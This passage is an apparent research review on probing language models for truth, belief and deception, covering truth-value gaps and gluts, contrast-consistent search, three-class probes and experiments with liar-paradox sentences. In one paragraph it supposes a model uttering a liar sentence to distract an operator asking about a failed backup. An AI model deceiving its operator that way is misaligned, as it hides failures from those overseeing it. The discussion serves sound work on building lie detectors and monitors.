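Llama-3.1-70B gave "Yes" an average probability of 0.58 when asked whether "you" have hearing, touch, smell and taste, but only 0.12 when asked whether language models in general do. Models that wrote out their reasoning often seemed to take "you" to mean the user. A detector that doesn't identify whom a statement is about may therefore give a score that is sensible only for a different claim.

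Kaiser and Enderby also point out that a truthful model may lack self-knowledge. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), for example, put models into an artificial "pain state" that changed their behaviour and that a probe could still detect where the answer formed. The models reported the state no more often than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. If such a model writes "I notice nothing unusual", a probe for the state would contradict it, but this wouldn't make the statement a lie, because the model could be in the state without believing that it is.

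Other evidence on self-reports is mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can sometimes describe their internal states accurately, based on experiments that inserted concepts into their activations. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) examined about 90,000 continuations from two families of open models. The models' claims about their own minds depended on how the question was framed, and Šekrst found no sign that they depended on an internal state. People who build detectors shouldn't assume that every statement a model makes about itself reflects a settled belief.

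### A model that utters the liar need not be lying

A detector of truth has to handle the liar paradox, by abstaining or by one of the other designs, whereas a detector of belief only has to report the model's attitude to the liar sentence. If a bad argument has led the model to believe the sentence, the right output is BELIEVED. If the model has no belief either way, the right output is NOT BELIEVED, which doesn't imply that the sentence is neither true nor false.

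For a detector of deceit, the model's purpose matters most. A model that writes "This sentence is not true" in a logic lesson is giving an example, so the detector should not flag it. If the model writes the same sentence to distract an operator who has asked about a failed backup, it may be trying to deceive, even if it has no view on whether the sentence is true.

"I am lying" also need not be paradoxical. If lying means asserting what one believes to be false, the sentence means "I believe this sentence to be false." A model that believes it to be false is therefore lying, even though the sentence is true. Otherwise, the model isn't lying and the sentence is false. A paradox arises only if a lie must also *be* false, and then only for a model that believes the sentence to be false. Under the first definition, a lie detector can classify the sentence correctly in either case if it can determine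 what the model believes.

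## Whether probe scores show gaps or gluts

There is good reason for a detector to print NEITHER or BOTH only if the model's activations for such statements differ from those for ordinary true and false ones. Researchers have found a signal that marks a third kind of statement, but so far the evidence ties it to unfamiliar names, and there is little reason yet to think it marks a missing truth value.

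### What would count as a gap or a glut

Suppose a designer trains one classifier for each of Belnap and Dunn's two questions, so that every statement gets a truth score and a falsity score from 0 to 1. A gap would show up as two low scores and a glut as two high ones. An ordinary truth probe can't produce either pattern, because its falsity score is 1 minus its truth score. The closest it can come is 0.5 for both, which has many other causes.

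Adding a second classifier for falsity doesn't help if every training statement is plainly true or plainly false. The falsity labels are then the truth labels reversed, so logistic regression would learn exactly the opposite direction. The training data therefore also need statements that are neither plainly true nor plainly false, and the classifiers may learn anything those statements have in common.

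One could also run a single truth probe on a statement and its negation. Low scores for both "The backup ran" and "The backup did not run" would suggest a gap, and high scores for both would suggest a glut. This test works only if a statement is false exactly when its negation is true, which isn't the case for every English sentence.

Even two low scores don't establish a gap, because ignorance could also produce them. A model that has never come across the name Tarvosk has no grounds for accepting or rejecting the claim that the city is in Poland. Two high scores could likewise come from contradictory training text rather than a glut. The convincing case for a gap would be a statement that scores low on both counts even though the model has every relevant fact.

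### A training rule that penalises both

One well-known early method trained probes in a way that discouraged both patterns. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without telling it which statements are true. They turned a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The probe gives these texts the scores p⁺ and p⁻. Training then makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

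loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The second is zero when at least one of the scores is 0.

| Pattern | p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" is true | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "No" is true | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gap | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Glut | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

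Training rewards the probe for treating every statement as either true or false. It penalizes a gap four times as much as indecision, and a glut eight times as much.

Burns and colleagues intended this, and they describe the second term as imposing the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. That description fits the two terms together better than it fits the second term alone. The second term penalises gluts but not gaps, so it is closer to a ban on contradictions. A probe trained on that term alone could score every text 0, as if nothing were ever true, because only the first term penalises gaps.

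The formula can also produce scores that look like a faint gap. If the probe can't tell the two texts of a pair apart, it has to give both the same score. The loss is lowest when that score is 0.4, where it is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2, compared with 0.25 at 0.5. An experimenter shouldn't conclude from two scores of 0.4 that the model leans towards "neither", because those scores minimise the loss for any question the probe can't decide.

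A strong gap or glut that survived training would disappear in the last step, when the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ to answer the question. A gap gives the average of 0 and 1, and a glut the average of 1 and 0, so both score 0.5, the same as indecision.

These choices were reasonable for Burns and colleagues, who were interested in questions with well-defined answers. But a probe trained in this way can't provide evidence that models recognise only two truth values, because the training pushed it towards that result. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) discusses evidence that the first term may matter little, and that the paired texts and standard unsupervised methods account for much of the method's performance. The pairs have the same limitation, though, because they offer only "Yes" and "No". *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language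 Models* (2025) still builds its own measures on the loss.

### Probes with a third class

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, is the most direct search for a third signal. They studied 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, using three datasets of statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Each dataset contains true statements, false statements and statements labelled "neither", such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

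Staakess and Marbate are invented city names. The researchers generated 500 such names with a program that had learned from real names which groups of letters tend to follow one another. They discarded any name that appeared in a database of places or closely matched a real city in a web search, which left 219.

They then trained three classifiers, is-true, is-false and is-neither, each of which separates one class from the other two. These classifiers search all the tokens of a statement for the most informative ones, while most probes read only the last token. A final step converts the three scores into probabilities for "true", "false" and "neither".

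Ordinary probes did badly on the invented names. In Llama-3-8B, a difference-of-means probe separated true from false statements about cities well, but it also placed most statements about invented cities in its confident regions for TRUE or FALSE. Conformal prediction, which should have made the probe abstain on unusual input, therefore failed to do so for most of these statements. An operator can't assume that a statement about an unknown place will score near one half.

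The three-class probes did substantially better, and the version that searches all the tokens also transferred best to datasets it wasn't trained on. So the activations contain information that separates statements about invented things from true and false statements about real ones.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that truth and falsity don't lie on a single axis. They compared the is-true and is-false directions using the effective rank, which is 1 if the two directions lie on one line and 2 if they are perpendicular and equally long. The effective rank was 1.93 for their probe and 1.73 for a simpler three-class probe that read only the last token. If the two directions aren't opposites, a statement can score low on both, as a gap requires.

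But the way they trained the classifiers could produce this result even if truth and falsity shared an axis. Suppose activations had only two entries, with true statements at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and statements about invented things at (0, 1). The first entry represents truth, and the second represents only that the names are unfamiliar. Each classifier is a support vector machine, so its direction is the one that separates its class from the rest by the widest margin.

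| Classifier | Direction | Score for true | Score for false | Score for invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is-true | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| is-false | (−1, −1) | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The two directions are perpendicular, so their effective rank is 2. Each has to exclude the invented statements as well as the other class, so the two aren't opposites. Unfamiliarity alone makes the invented statements score low on both truth and falsity, which is the gap pattern. An effective rank of 1.93 is therefore compatible with one axis for truth and another for unfamiliar names.

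### What "neither" means in these experiments

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad label a statement "neither" if the model's knowledge doesn't sufficiently support either the statement or its negation. Their example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo", is false, but it would count as "neither" for a model that had never encountered Bissau. They used invented names because a model could hardly have learned anything about them.

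This is a sensible way to study ignorance, but a model not knowing whether a sentence is true is different from the sentence having no truth value. One of their illustrations suggests that the is-neither classifier distinguishes between the two. It includes a sentence that makes no factual claim and so is neither true nor false. The difference-of-means probe gave some of the sentence's tokens confident scores, while the is-neither classifier didn't respond. This is a single example from one model, but a classifier that detected missing truth values should have responded.

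The claim about Tarvosk would also be an informative test. In the cities dataset, the researchers paired every invented city with an invented country, and the last stage of training takes its positive examples only from the end of the statement, where the country's name is. "The city of Tarvosk is in Poland" ends with a familiar name, and the training examples don't include an invented city paired with a familiar country. The classifier might still respond, because the activations at "Poland" depend on the earlier word "Tarvosk".

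The experiments tell us even less about gluts. None of the datasets contains a statement that anyone would call both true and false, and each method of classifying statements would hide a glut if one occurred:

- The three-class probe converts its scores with a function called softmax, which makes the three probabilities add up to 1. Scores of 4 for "true", 4 for "false" and 0 for "neither" become 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. Scores of 0, 0 and −4 give exactly the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences. Strong evidence on both sides is then indistinguishable from middling evidence on both sides.
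- The two-class probes with conformal prediction give the label "neither" whenever the set of possible labels doesn't contain exactly one. A set containing both TRUE and FALSE, which might suggest a glut, gets the same label as an empty set.
- When the researchers asked the models directly, one of the options was that the statement is true, false and neither all at once. They included it as a sanity check, and treated a model that favoured it as having failed to follow the instructions.

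It is also unclear whether the models use the third, "neither" signal. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted activations along the is-true direction and measured how much more this affected the correct ending of a statement than a random ending. The standardised effect was 0.439, compared with 0.155 for the difference-of-means direction, which is good evidence that the model uses something close to the is-true direction. But they ran this test only on truth directions, so the "neither" signal meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standard for accuracy but hasn't yet been tested against their standard for use.

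### Invented places and fictional ones

If the signal marked statements without a truth value, we might expect it to treat different kinds of such statements alike. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared the statements about invented things with statements about well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." They used the same 16-model format and the same three subject areas, and they treat both kinds as having no truth value in the real world. A model has probably read about Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants, but is unlikely to have read about the invented things.

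In activation space, statements about invented things lay fairly close to ordinary true and false statements, while the fictional ones formed a separate cluster. Spelling doesn't explain this well, because the fictional statements lay closest to the factual ones in the dataset of word definitions, where the fictional names differed most from ordinary names in spelling.

Dies and colleagues then tested how easily a probe confuses each kind of "neither" statement with true statements. They trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then moved one kind of "neither" statement into the true class and retrained the probe. The table shows how many true test statements went from TRUE to not TRUE as a result. As a control, they tried random vectors statistically similar to real activations.

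| Dataset | Invented things added | Fictional things added | Random vectors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Medicines | 4.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Word definitions | 32.7% | 4.1% | 2.6% |

The original probe had labelled only about 70% of those statements TRUE, so 32.7% is a large loss, nearly half of its TRUE labels. For cities, though, the invented names had hardly more effect than random vectors.

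Dies and colleagues describe these changes as retracted beliefs. This is generous, because only the probe's labels changed, while the model and its activations stayed the same. The figures measure how hard it is to group invented things with truths without shifting the boundary.

A second experiment did test the models' behaviour. The researchers put 100 statements about either invented or fictional things into the prompt, presented them as things to believe, and asked about true statements again. For cities, 36.3% of the answers changed from true to something else after the invented statements and 26.1% after the fictional ones. The difference was smaller but in the same direction for medicines (27.1% and 24.6%) and word definitions (21.4% and 18.4%).

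Dies and colleagues conclude that familiarity governs how stable the models' judgments are. This is a reasonable reading, and it counts against the idea that everything labelled "neither" shares one obvious feature. A shared feature is still possible, because their distance measure covers every dimension of the activations, and two groups could be far apart overall but have similar values along one direction.

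Fictional statements are also an awkward example of a gap, since many people would call it true that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific. The models may also treat such statements as true. When the researchers added to the true class only the fictional statements that match their stories, the losses on word definitions fell from 4.1% to 1.2%. Truth in a story seems fairly easy to group with ordinary truth, which fits the finding of Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues that truth probes can generalise to fictional truths.

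Two studies from July 2026 interpret similar signals as familiarity. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) treats its readout as a measure of how much a model has been exposed to a name, and explicitly not of truth. On that view, the score should rise steadily with the name's popularity. A missing truth value wouldn't produce that pattern, because a sentence doesn't gradually acquire a truth value as its subject becomes famous. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), which studies a family of Polish models, also distinguishes familiarity with a name from factual reliability, since a model can know a name well and still be wrong about who or what it refers to.

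### Sentences about mixed groups

A better test of gaps would use statements that involve no ignorance. In *Neither True nor False*, Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) found a good source of them in ordinary plurals. Suppose three of the five patients who took a drug improved. Neither "The patients improved" nor "The patients didn't improve" seems true. Linguists call this a homogeneity gap, and adults often judge both sentences to be neither completely true nor completely false.

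The prompt states exactly how many patients improved, so the model isn't missing any information. Adding the word "all" removes the gap, because "All the patients improved" is false and "Not all the patients improved" is true.

Nakshbandi and colleagues wrote 100 such scenarios and asked seven open models to answer "True", "False" or "Neither". On average, the models answered "Neither" to both the plural sentence and its negation in only 5% of scenarios, from 0% for the worst model to 15% for the best. They made almost no mistakes on the sentences with "all", so they had interpreted the scenarios correctly.

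The models answered "Neither" to the positive sentence in 40% of cases but to its negation in only 8%, and they judged the negation "False" in 84%. They apparently took one counterexample as enough to refute "The patients didn't improve".

Changing the prompt had mixed effects.

| Prompt | "Neither" to both | "False" to both |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 5% | 38% |
| Explanation of the rule for plurals | 11% | 53% |
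| Step-by-step reasoning | 1% | 55% |
| Listing every member of the group first | 14% | 32% |

The second prompt's 11% average comes mostly from one model, Yi-1.5, which rose from 1% to 56%. Llama-3.1 was given the same explicit explanation that both sentences are neither true nor false, but it answered "False" to both in 99% of scenarios. Step-by-step reasoning made the results worse because the models tended to restate the sentence with "all" before judging it. They did this in 92% of their explanations for calling the positive sentence false.

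One could defend answering "False" to both. If "The patients improved" means that all of them did, and "The patients didn't improve" means that none did, then both are false when only some improved, and there is no gap. The models' explanations often follow this reading. The human judgments count against it, but on this reading the models' answers reflect a different theory of plurals more than a failure of logic. The models are also small (7 to 9 billion parameters) and date from 2024 or earlier, so current frontier models might well answer differently.

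The example also shows a weakness in using a negation to measure falsity. "The patients didn't improve" means more than that "The patients improved" isn't true, so both can be false together. Depending on the model, the answers rejected both the sentence and its negation, as either "False" or "Neither", in 61% to 97% of scenarios. The models seldom answered "Neither", so they seldom recognised a gap. But a test of only whether they accepted each sentence would give the pattern low and low in most scenarios, which could be mistaken for recognising gaps. Contrast-consistent search relies on the same kind of pairing, so it is unsuitable for sentences like these.

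Nakshbandi and colleagues tested only the models' answers, not their activations, so their results don't show that the activations lack a gap. A model's activations might represent a plural sentence as neither true nor false even if the model answers "False", perhaps because it has learned that this is the usual answer when a sentence is not true.

### Gluts in models' answers

Most of the evidence for gluts also comes from models' answers. Allen and colleagues put Belnap and Dunn's two questions to six language models, asking in one prompt whether the model could verify a claim and in another whether it could refute it. They used 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two collections, one of difficult science questions and one of short factual questions. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

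About 30% of the results were gluts, in which a model both verified and refuted the same claim. Between 11% and 20% were gaps, in which it did neither. Every question had a known answer, and each claim paired a question with a right or wrong answer. There should therefore have been no gluts or gaps, and each glut was a model contradicting itself about an ordinary fact.

The rates also varied widely between model families. The rates below are for the short factual questions, with a prompt that asked for reasoning but gave no examples.

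| Family | Gluts | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 59.0% | about 0.1% |
| Llama | 52.9% | not stated |
| Claude | 19.6% | 30.4% |

If gluts reflected something about the claims, different models should have agreed on them more closely. The figures probably depend more on how readily each model goes along with a request to verify or refute than on the claims.

The two questions are still useful for deciding when to abstain. The gain of about 6 points in macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives true and false claims equal weight, came from giving a verdict only when exactly one of the two attempts succeeded. But the models then judged only about 54% of the claims, whereas they judged all of them when asked a single true-or-false question. The two scores therefore aren't directly comparable, and part of the gain may come from leaving out the harder claims.

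Allen and colleagues also report 92 gluts in a medical knowledge base. The knowledge base began with 228 statements about drugs, including some rules that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. One was that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, aren't addictive. A reasoning program combined this rule with the fact that Valium is a benzodiazepine and inferred that Valium isn't addictive. When the program consulted GPT-4o, the model couldn't verify this conclusion and refuted it.

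The model therefore answered simply FALSE. The glut arose because the program recorded both the faulty rule and the model's refutation of it. Opioids that the rules classified as non-addictive accounted for 25 of the 92 cases. The demonstration shows that a program can keep reasoning sensibly while it holds 92 contradictions and can identify where they are, but it provides no evidence that a language model represents anything as both true and false.

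*Breaking the Chains of Probability* (2026) comes closer to showing a glut within one model's answer. In the experiment it describes, four models gave separate scores for truth, indeterminacy and falsity. One sentence described a lie that saves an innocent person as both morally right and morally wrong. Its truth scores ranged from 0.6 to 1.0 and its falsity scores from 0.4 to 0.7. In 19 of 20 evaluations, the three scores added up to more than 1.

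This is the pattern that a glut requires, but the wording of the sentence makes it likely even without a glut. A model could give high scores to both sides because it thinks that lying is right in one respect and wrong in another, which isn't a contradiction. We also can't use the numbers that a model writes down to infer what two classifiers would find in its activations.

### Separating ignorance from a missing truth value

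Researchers could run a much better test with existing sentences. It would need statements that are unfamiliar but have a truth value, or familiar but lack one. For example, the second row of the table is a true statement from the medicines dataset about an obscure drug.

| Statement | Unfamiliar name? | Truth value |
|---|---|---|
| "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." | Yes | Disputed |
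| "PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors." | Perhaps | True |
| "The patients improved", when three of five did | No | Neither, on the usual analysis |
| "All the patients improved", when three of five did | No | False |

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained their is-neither classifier on statements like the one in the first row, for which both explanations predict the same response. The explanations predict different responses to the second and third rows. A classifier that detects unfamiliarity should respond to the statements about obscure drugs but not to those about the patients, while one that detects gaps should do the opposite. Both datasets are public, and the models are small enough to run on a single graphics card.

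The first result might be hard to interpret because surrounding text can change a probe's scores. A probe trained on isolated statements could score oddly on a sentence that follows a description of five patients. If is-neither did not respond, the reason could be the longer text rather than the absence of a gap. It would therefore be better to train new truth and falsity classifiers on sentences that follow such descriptions, using only groups in which everyone improved or nobody did, so that every training sentence is plainly true or false.

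With only those two classes, the classifiers would learn opposite directions, so the designer would have to add a third class with a different source of gaps, such as sentences that presuppose something the description rules out. "The fourth patient stopped smoking" is one if the description says this patient never smoked. Many philosophers of language would call it neither true nor false, and it contains no unfamiliar names. If classifiers trained on such sentences also gave low truth and falsity scores to "The patients improved" for a mixed group, the two kinds of sentence would share something that ignorance can't explain.

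The sentence with "all" would be the control. It follows the same description of five patients as the plural sentence, and it should get a low truth score and a high falsity score. If the plural sentence got those scores too, the activations would match what most of the models printed, and there would be no sign of a hidden gap.

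## What happens inside models that read liar sentences

Those gap and glut experiments used no liar sentences. Some researchers have recorded a model's activations while it reads "This sentence is false" and similar sentences, but they were measuring other things. No published study seems to have trained a truth probe on ordinary statements and then reported its scores for liar sentences.

### Can models read self-referential sentences?

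We can't learn much about the liar sentence from a model that misunderstands "this sentence", and this was a real concern in 2024. *I am a Strange Dataset* (Thrush, Moore and colleagues, 2024) contains 200 sentence openings, each with one true and one false ending. For example, "The penultimate word in this sentence is" becomes true if we add "is" and false if we add "sentence". Guessing gives a score of 50%. Untrained people scored 89–93%, GPT-4 scored in the 60s, and the other models scored close to chance.

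The models also did badly when the same claims were about a different sentence, so they struggled with counting and locating words in general. Self-reference was probably not the main difficulty, although GPT-4 did seem to find the self-referential versions harder.

Those scores are now out of date, and newer tests use real paradoxes. *ParaSuite* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark in which models have to identify and explain the contradiction in a paradox. In October 2026, Bae gave four open models 16 liar sentences and 16 truth-tellers. Qwen3-VL-8B, which has only 8 billion parameters, correctly called every liar sentence inconsistent and every truth-teller underdetermined. How well models understand self-referential sentences in general is still an open question, and *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of research on language about language, lists it among the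 topics to study.

A model can also get the right answer from memory. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on Moore's paradox, found in sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence may be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The models mostly recognised the problem, even in unfamiliar wording, but their written reasoning suggested that they were recalling facts about the paradox and applying them as rules. The liar paradox is at least as famous, so an experiment needs liar sentences that a model can't recognise from a textbook.

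### A study with 106 measures

The largest study of activations is Bae's earlier paper, *When Self-Reference Fails to Close* (April 2026). Bae ran 300 prompts in 14 groups through the same Qwen model, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and two Llama models with 11 and 70 billion parameters. Bae calculated up to 106 measures for each prompt, two of which matter most here.

The first is the effective rank of the model's attention. Attention is the step in which each token draws information from earlier tokens. It produces a table of numbers with one row per token, and we can break this table down into independent patterns. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the table that the patterns account for, then

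effective rank = exp(−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …))

Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern accounts for 97% and three others for 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. A high value means that attention is spread over many patterns.

The second is a true-minus-false score for each layer. A model chooses its next word by comparing its final vector with a stored vector for every word. Bae made the same comparison at each layer, using only the words "True" and "False":

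τ = h · (v_True − v_False)

Here h is the activation vector at that layer, and the two v's are the stored vectors. A positive score means h favors the output "True". Bae also counted how often the score changed sign from one layer to the next, as an indicator of an unstable truth value.

This score measures how close the model is to printing a certain word, which may not match what the model represents as true. It doesn't come from a trained truth probe. The stored vectors are also meant for the last layer and may mean little in the early ones. In the October study, Bae warned that a truth direction from one layer may not be meaningful in another, and trained a separate one for each layer.

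The April study found large differences between paradoxes and harmless self-reference, such as "This sentence has five words". Bae called a difference large if it was more than 0.8 standard deviations. The differences nearly disappeared when Bae compared paradoxes with hard reasoning that involved no paradox. There were 397 comparisons, covering 106 measures in each of four models, except for 27 measures that were unavailable for the 70-billion-parameter model.

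| Comparison | Significant differences | Large differences |
|---|---|---|
| Paradoxes and harmless self-reference | 281 of 397 | 198 |
| Paradoxes and hard ordinary reasoning | 56 of 397 | 9 |
| "This sentence is false" and "That sentence is false", and similar pairs | 42 of 387 | 5 |

Most of the difference between paradoxes and harmless self-reference, such as "This sentence has five words", therefore also appears between hard problems and harmless self-reference. Effective rank follows the same pattern. In the layers Bae sampled, it was at least 2.3 standard deviations higher for paradoxes than for harmless self-reference, but only 0.2 to 0.6 standard deviations higher than for hard reasoning.

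In Qwen and Gemma, the true-minus-false score at the last layer was lower for paradoxes than for hard reasoning, and these were some of the clearest remaining differences. The lower score might come from the paradox itself or from the word "false", which many liar sentences contain.

The 30 pairs with "This" and "That" come closest to isolating self-reference, and they produced the fewest large differences. Even these results are hard to interpret. Some of the measures concern the self-referential words themselves, so changing one of those words could directly change the measures. "That sentence is false" is an odd control because, without an earlier sentence, it has nothing to refer to.

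### Failed predictions and a late grouping

Bae made five predictions before running the tests. The best supported was that paradoxes would raise the effective rank above that of ordinary control prompts. This held in Qwen, in the larger Llama, and in Gemma, which Bae added later and tested separately. In the smaller Llama, the effective rank was also higher for paradoxes, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

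The other predictions had less support. One compared paradoxes with nonsense and another compared them with hard ordinary reasoning, and neither held in the original three models. Bae's explanation, that nonsense and hard reasoning raise the same measures, may well be right, but it also suggests that the measures respond to difficult or strange text in general. A prediction about how fast activations grow between layers held in two models, but the effect was not statistically significant in a third and went in the opposite direction in Gemma.

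The comparison that gave 281 of 397 wasn't among the five predictions. Bae noticed the contrast between paradoxes and harmless self-reference in an earlier round of data, regrouped the prompts accordingly, and retested the groups on a larger set with the same design and kinds of model. *When Self-Reference Fails to Close* acknowledges that this isn't an independent replication. The "paradox" group is also mixed, since it includes infinite regresses and sentences in the style of Gödel's G, which can be true without contradiction.

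Bae also reports that paradoxes led to contradictory replies 34 to 56 percentage points more often than control prompts did. But Bae counted a reply as contradictory if it contained both affirmative and negative words. "If it is true, then it is false" would probably count, although it correctly explains the liar sentence.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) misreports Bae's main finding. It cites the study as showing that attention rank collapses when models read paradoxes, but Bae found that the rank increased.

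### The same models with matched wording

In October, Bae replaced the paper with a new study of the same four models, and its controls are much better. The main test used the 56 circular sets of sentences that each have exactly one consistent solution, so "inconsistent" was always a wrong answer. Each set had two twins with the same solution:

- A grounded twin replaced the references that closed the circle with the words "the constant TRUE" or "the constant FALSE".
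- A constraint twin stated the same conditions about named bits, without any talk of truth.

Bae trained a difference-of-means truth probe on 128 arithmetic statements such as "the sum of 35 and 34 equals 70", half of them true. The probe then scored the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. The AUROC measures how well these scores separated questions whose correct answer was TRUE from those whose correct answer was FALSE.

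| Problem | AUROC of the truth probe | Answered "inconsistent" | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 0.44–0.51 | 45% | 32% |
| Grounded twin | 0.69–0.85 | 14% | 72% |
| Constraint twin | 0.52–0.60 | 9% | 18% |

If we saw only the first two rows, we might think that circular talk about truth destroys the truth signal. The third row counts against this. The probe did almost as badly on constraint twins, which don't mention truth at all. A simpler explanation is that the model hasn't worked out the answer by the end of the question, so there is nothing yet for the probe to find. (The answer might also be present in a form that a linear probe can't read.)

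The models' answers depend on the talk about truth. They seldom called constraint twins inconsistent, though they got most of the twins wrong. Bae concludes that the models treat circular talk about truth as a sign of contradiction whenever they can't work out the value. This gives the right answer for the liar and the wrong one for all 56 circular sets.

The April findings on attention didn't recur when Bae tested circular problems. Bae predicted that attention would be more spread out for these problems than for their grounded twins, but the difference was 0.0009 in the opposite direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. The test wasn't a direct replication, because the circular problems have solutions and Bae measured attention only from the last 32 tokens, which had the same wording in both versions. Still, the difference was several standard deviations in April and tiny with matched wording.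 Text length may explain part of the April result, because longer texts have more rows and so more room for different patterns. When Bae adjusted the April data for length, 237 of the 397 comparisons remained significant.

Bae also trained a classifier to pick out the circular member of each pair from 15 internal measures. It was almost perfect when trained and tested on the same model. When trained on three models and tested on the fourth, it had an AUROC of 0.98 on the larger Llama but 0.05 on Gemma, where it got nearly every pair backwards. An operator therefore couldn't rely on such a classifier to detect paradoxes in a model it wasn't trained on.

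### Two small probe experiments

Jansma's experiment comes closest to testing a truth probe on paradoxes. The toy probe did well on plain sentences, with an AUROC of 0.98 and mistakes only in arithmetic. It also did well on harmless self-reference. Jansma reports that the scores were "all over the place" on sentences such as "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE", but gives no figures.

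No score could have produced a correct verdict on those sentences, so we can't learn anything about the model from the mistakes. The scatter in the scores is more interesting, but it may come from the sentences' unusual subject. The experiment needed a control like "The truth probe's score for 'Paris is in France' evaluates to FALSE", which has nearly the same vocabulary and is false if the probe works. If the scores for such sentences were just as scattered, self-reference would not be the cause.

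In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) trained probes on prompts that included the liar sentence. The probes were meant to detect whether a statement makes sense, rather than whether it is true. Lee wrote 85 prompts based on 17 cases, such as "This sentence is false", a figure that is both a square and a circle, and a barber who shaves all and only the villagers who don't shave themselves. Each case had three rewordings and one coherent control. Lee had Gemma 3 4B label each prompt as coherent, a contradiction, a paradox or underdetermined.

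Only 32 of the 85 prompts were paradoxes, but the model gave that label to 58, including 8 of the 17 coherent controls. Its activations were more informative than these labels suggest. A linear probe at layer 18 of 34 separated coherent prompts from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 on cases it hadn't seen in training. Classifiers that used only the wording or length reached at most 0.54.

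So the model seems to register that something is wrong with these statements. But Lee's probe puts the liar in the same class as the square circle, which is simply false, so this doesn't mean that the model represents the liar as neither true nor false. The probe may also have picked up some difference in how controls read, because all the coherent prompts were controls that Lee wrote to accompany the others. The liar's control, "The previous sentence is false", had no previous sentence to refer to.

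### Liar sentences that depend on one fact

Some truth probes turned out to have learned the wrong thing. Jayabahu concludes from these failures that we need test cases in which the possible explanations predict different outputs to establish what any probe measures. A probe that responds to a liar sentence may be responding to the paradox, the wording, the topic or an answer the model hasn't worked out.

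The answer about Riga, in which a sentence is paradoxical only because of geography, can be used to separate them. Each row of the table differs from the next by one word, and the last sentence of the answer is the same within each column.

| First two sentences | "Most sentences in this answer are false." | "Most sentences in this answer are true." |
|---|---|---|
| "Riga is in Latvia. Riga is in Europe." | False | True |
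| "Riga is in Latvia. Riga is in Estonia." | Paradoxical | Truth-teller |
| "Riga is in Lithuania. Riga is in Estonia." | True | False |

Researchers could generate hundreds of such answers from a list of cities. A classifier that sees only the words couldn't tell the rows apart unless it knew where the cities are. A model is also unlikely to have read about these particular paradoxes.

The probe would need separate truth and falsity classifiers, trained on answers whose last sentence is plainly true, is plainly false, or presupposes something untrue. The training data should not include liar or truth-teller sentences.

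Before using the classifiers on paradoxes, the researchers should check that the classifiers can produce both patterns, two low scores and two high scores. To test for two low scores, they could use sentences like those of Nakshbandi and colleagues, such as "The patients improved" when only three of five did. Two high scores are harder to test for because no ordinary sentence is agreed to be both true and false. The nearest substitute is "The backup ran" when one log records that it ran and another that it failed. If the classifiers can't give two high scores there, their failure to do so for the liar sentence would mean very little.

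### Controls for context, topic and difficulty

The paradoxical sentence follows one true and one false sentence, so a probe whose score partly reflects the surrounding text would give it a middling score, which could be mistaken for the answer "one half". To rule this out, the same two sentences should also appear before "At least one of the first two sentences is false", which is true, and "Both of the first two sentences are false", which is false. The paradox is a plausible cause of a middling score only if both of these control sentences get clear scores.

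True and false statements about famous paradoxes would control for the topic, such as "Ancient Greek philosophers discussed the liar paradox" (true) and "The liar paradox is a theorem about triangles" (false). A classifier that treats these like the paradoxical sentence is detecting the topic. This is a serious possibility, given how readily Gemma labelled coherent statements as paradoxes.

Difficulty is the hardest thing to control. Bae's results suggest that a problem the model hasn't solved can leave no readable truth signal, even if it has an ordinary answer. The researchers should therefore use only models that reliably get the first and last rows of the table right. They should also take the scores both at the end of the answer and when the model rereads its last sentence after reasoning about it. The word "paradox" could affect the second score if the model has just written "this is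 a paradox". The researchers could measure that effect by comparing the score with those from cases in which the model considered a paradox and correctly rejected it.

### What each answer predicts

The paradoxical sentence alone can't distinguish all the designs, so the table also includes the truth-teller and a third sentence, "This sentence is true or it is not true." Kripke's least fixed point gives the third sentence no value, while repeated evaluation settles on TRUE.

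| Answer | Paradoxical sentence | Truth-teller | "This sentence is true or it is not true." |
|---|---|---|---|
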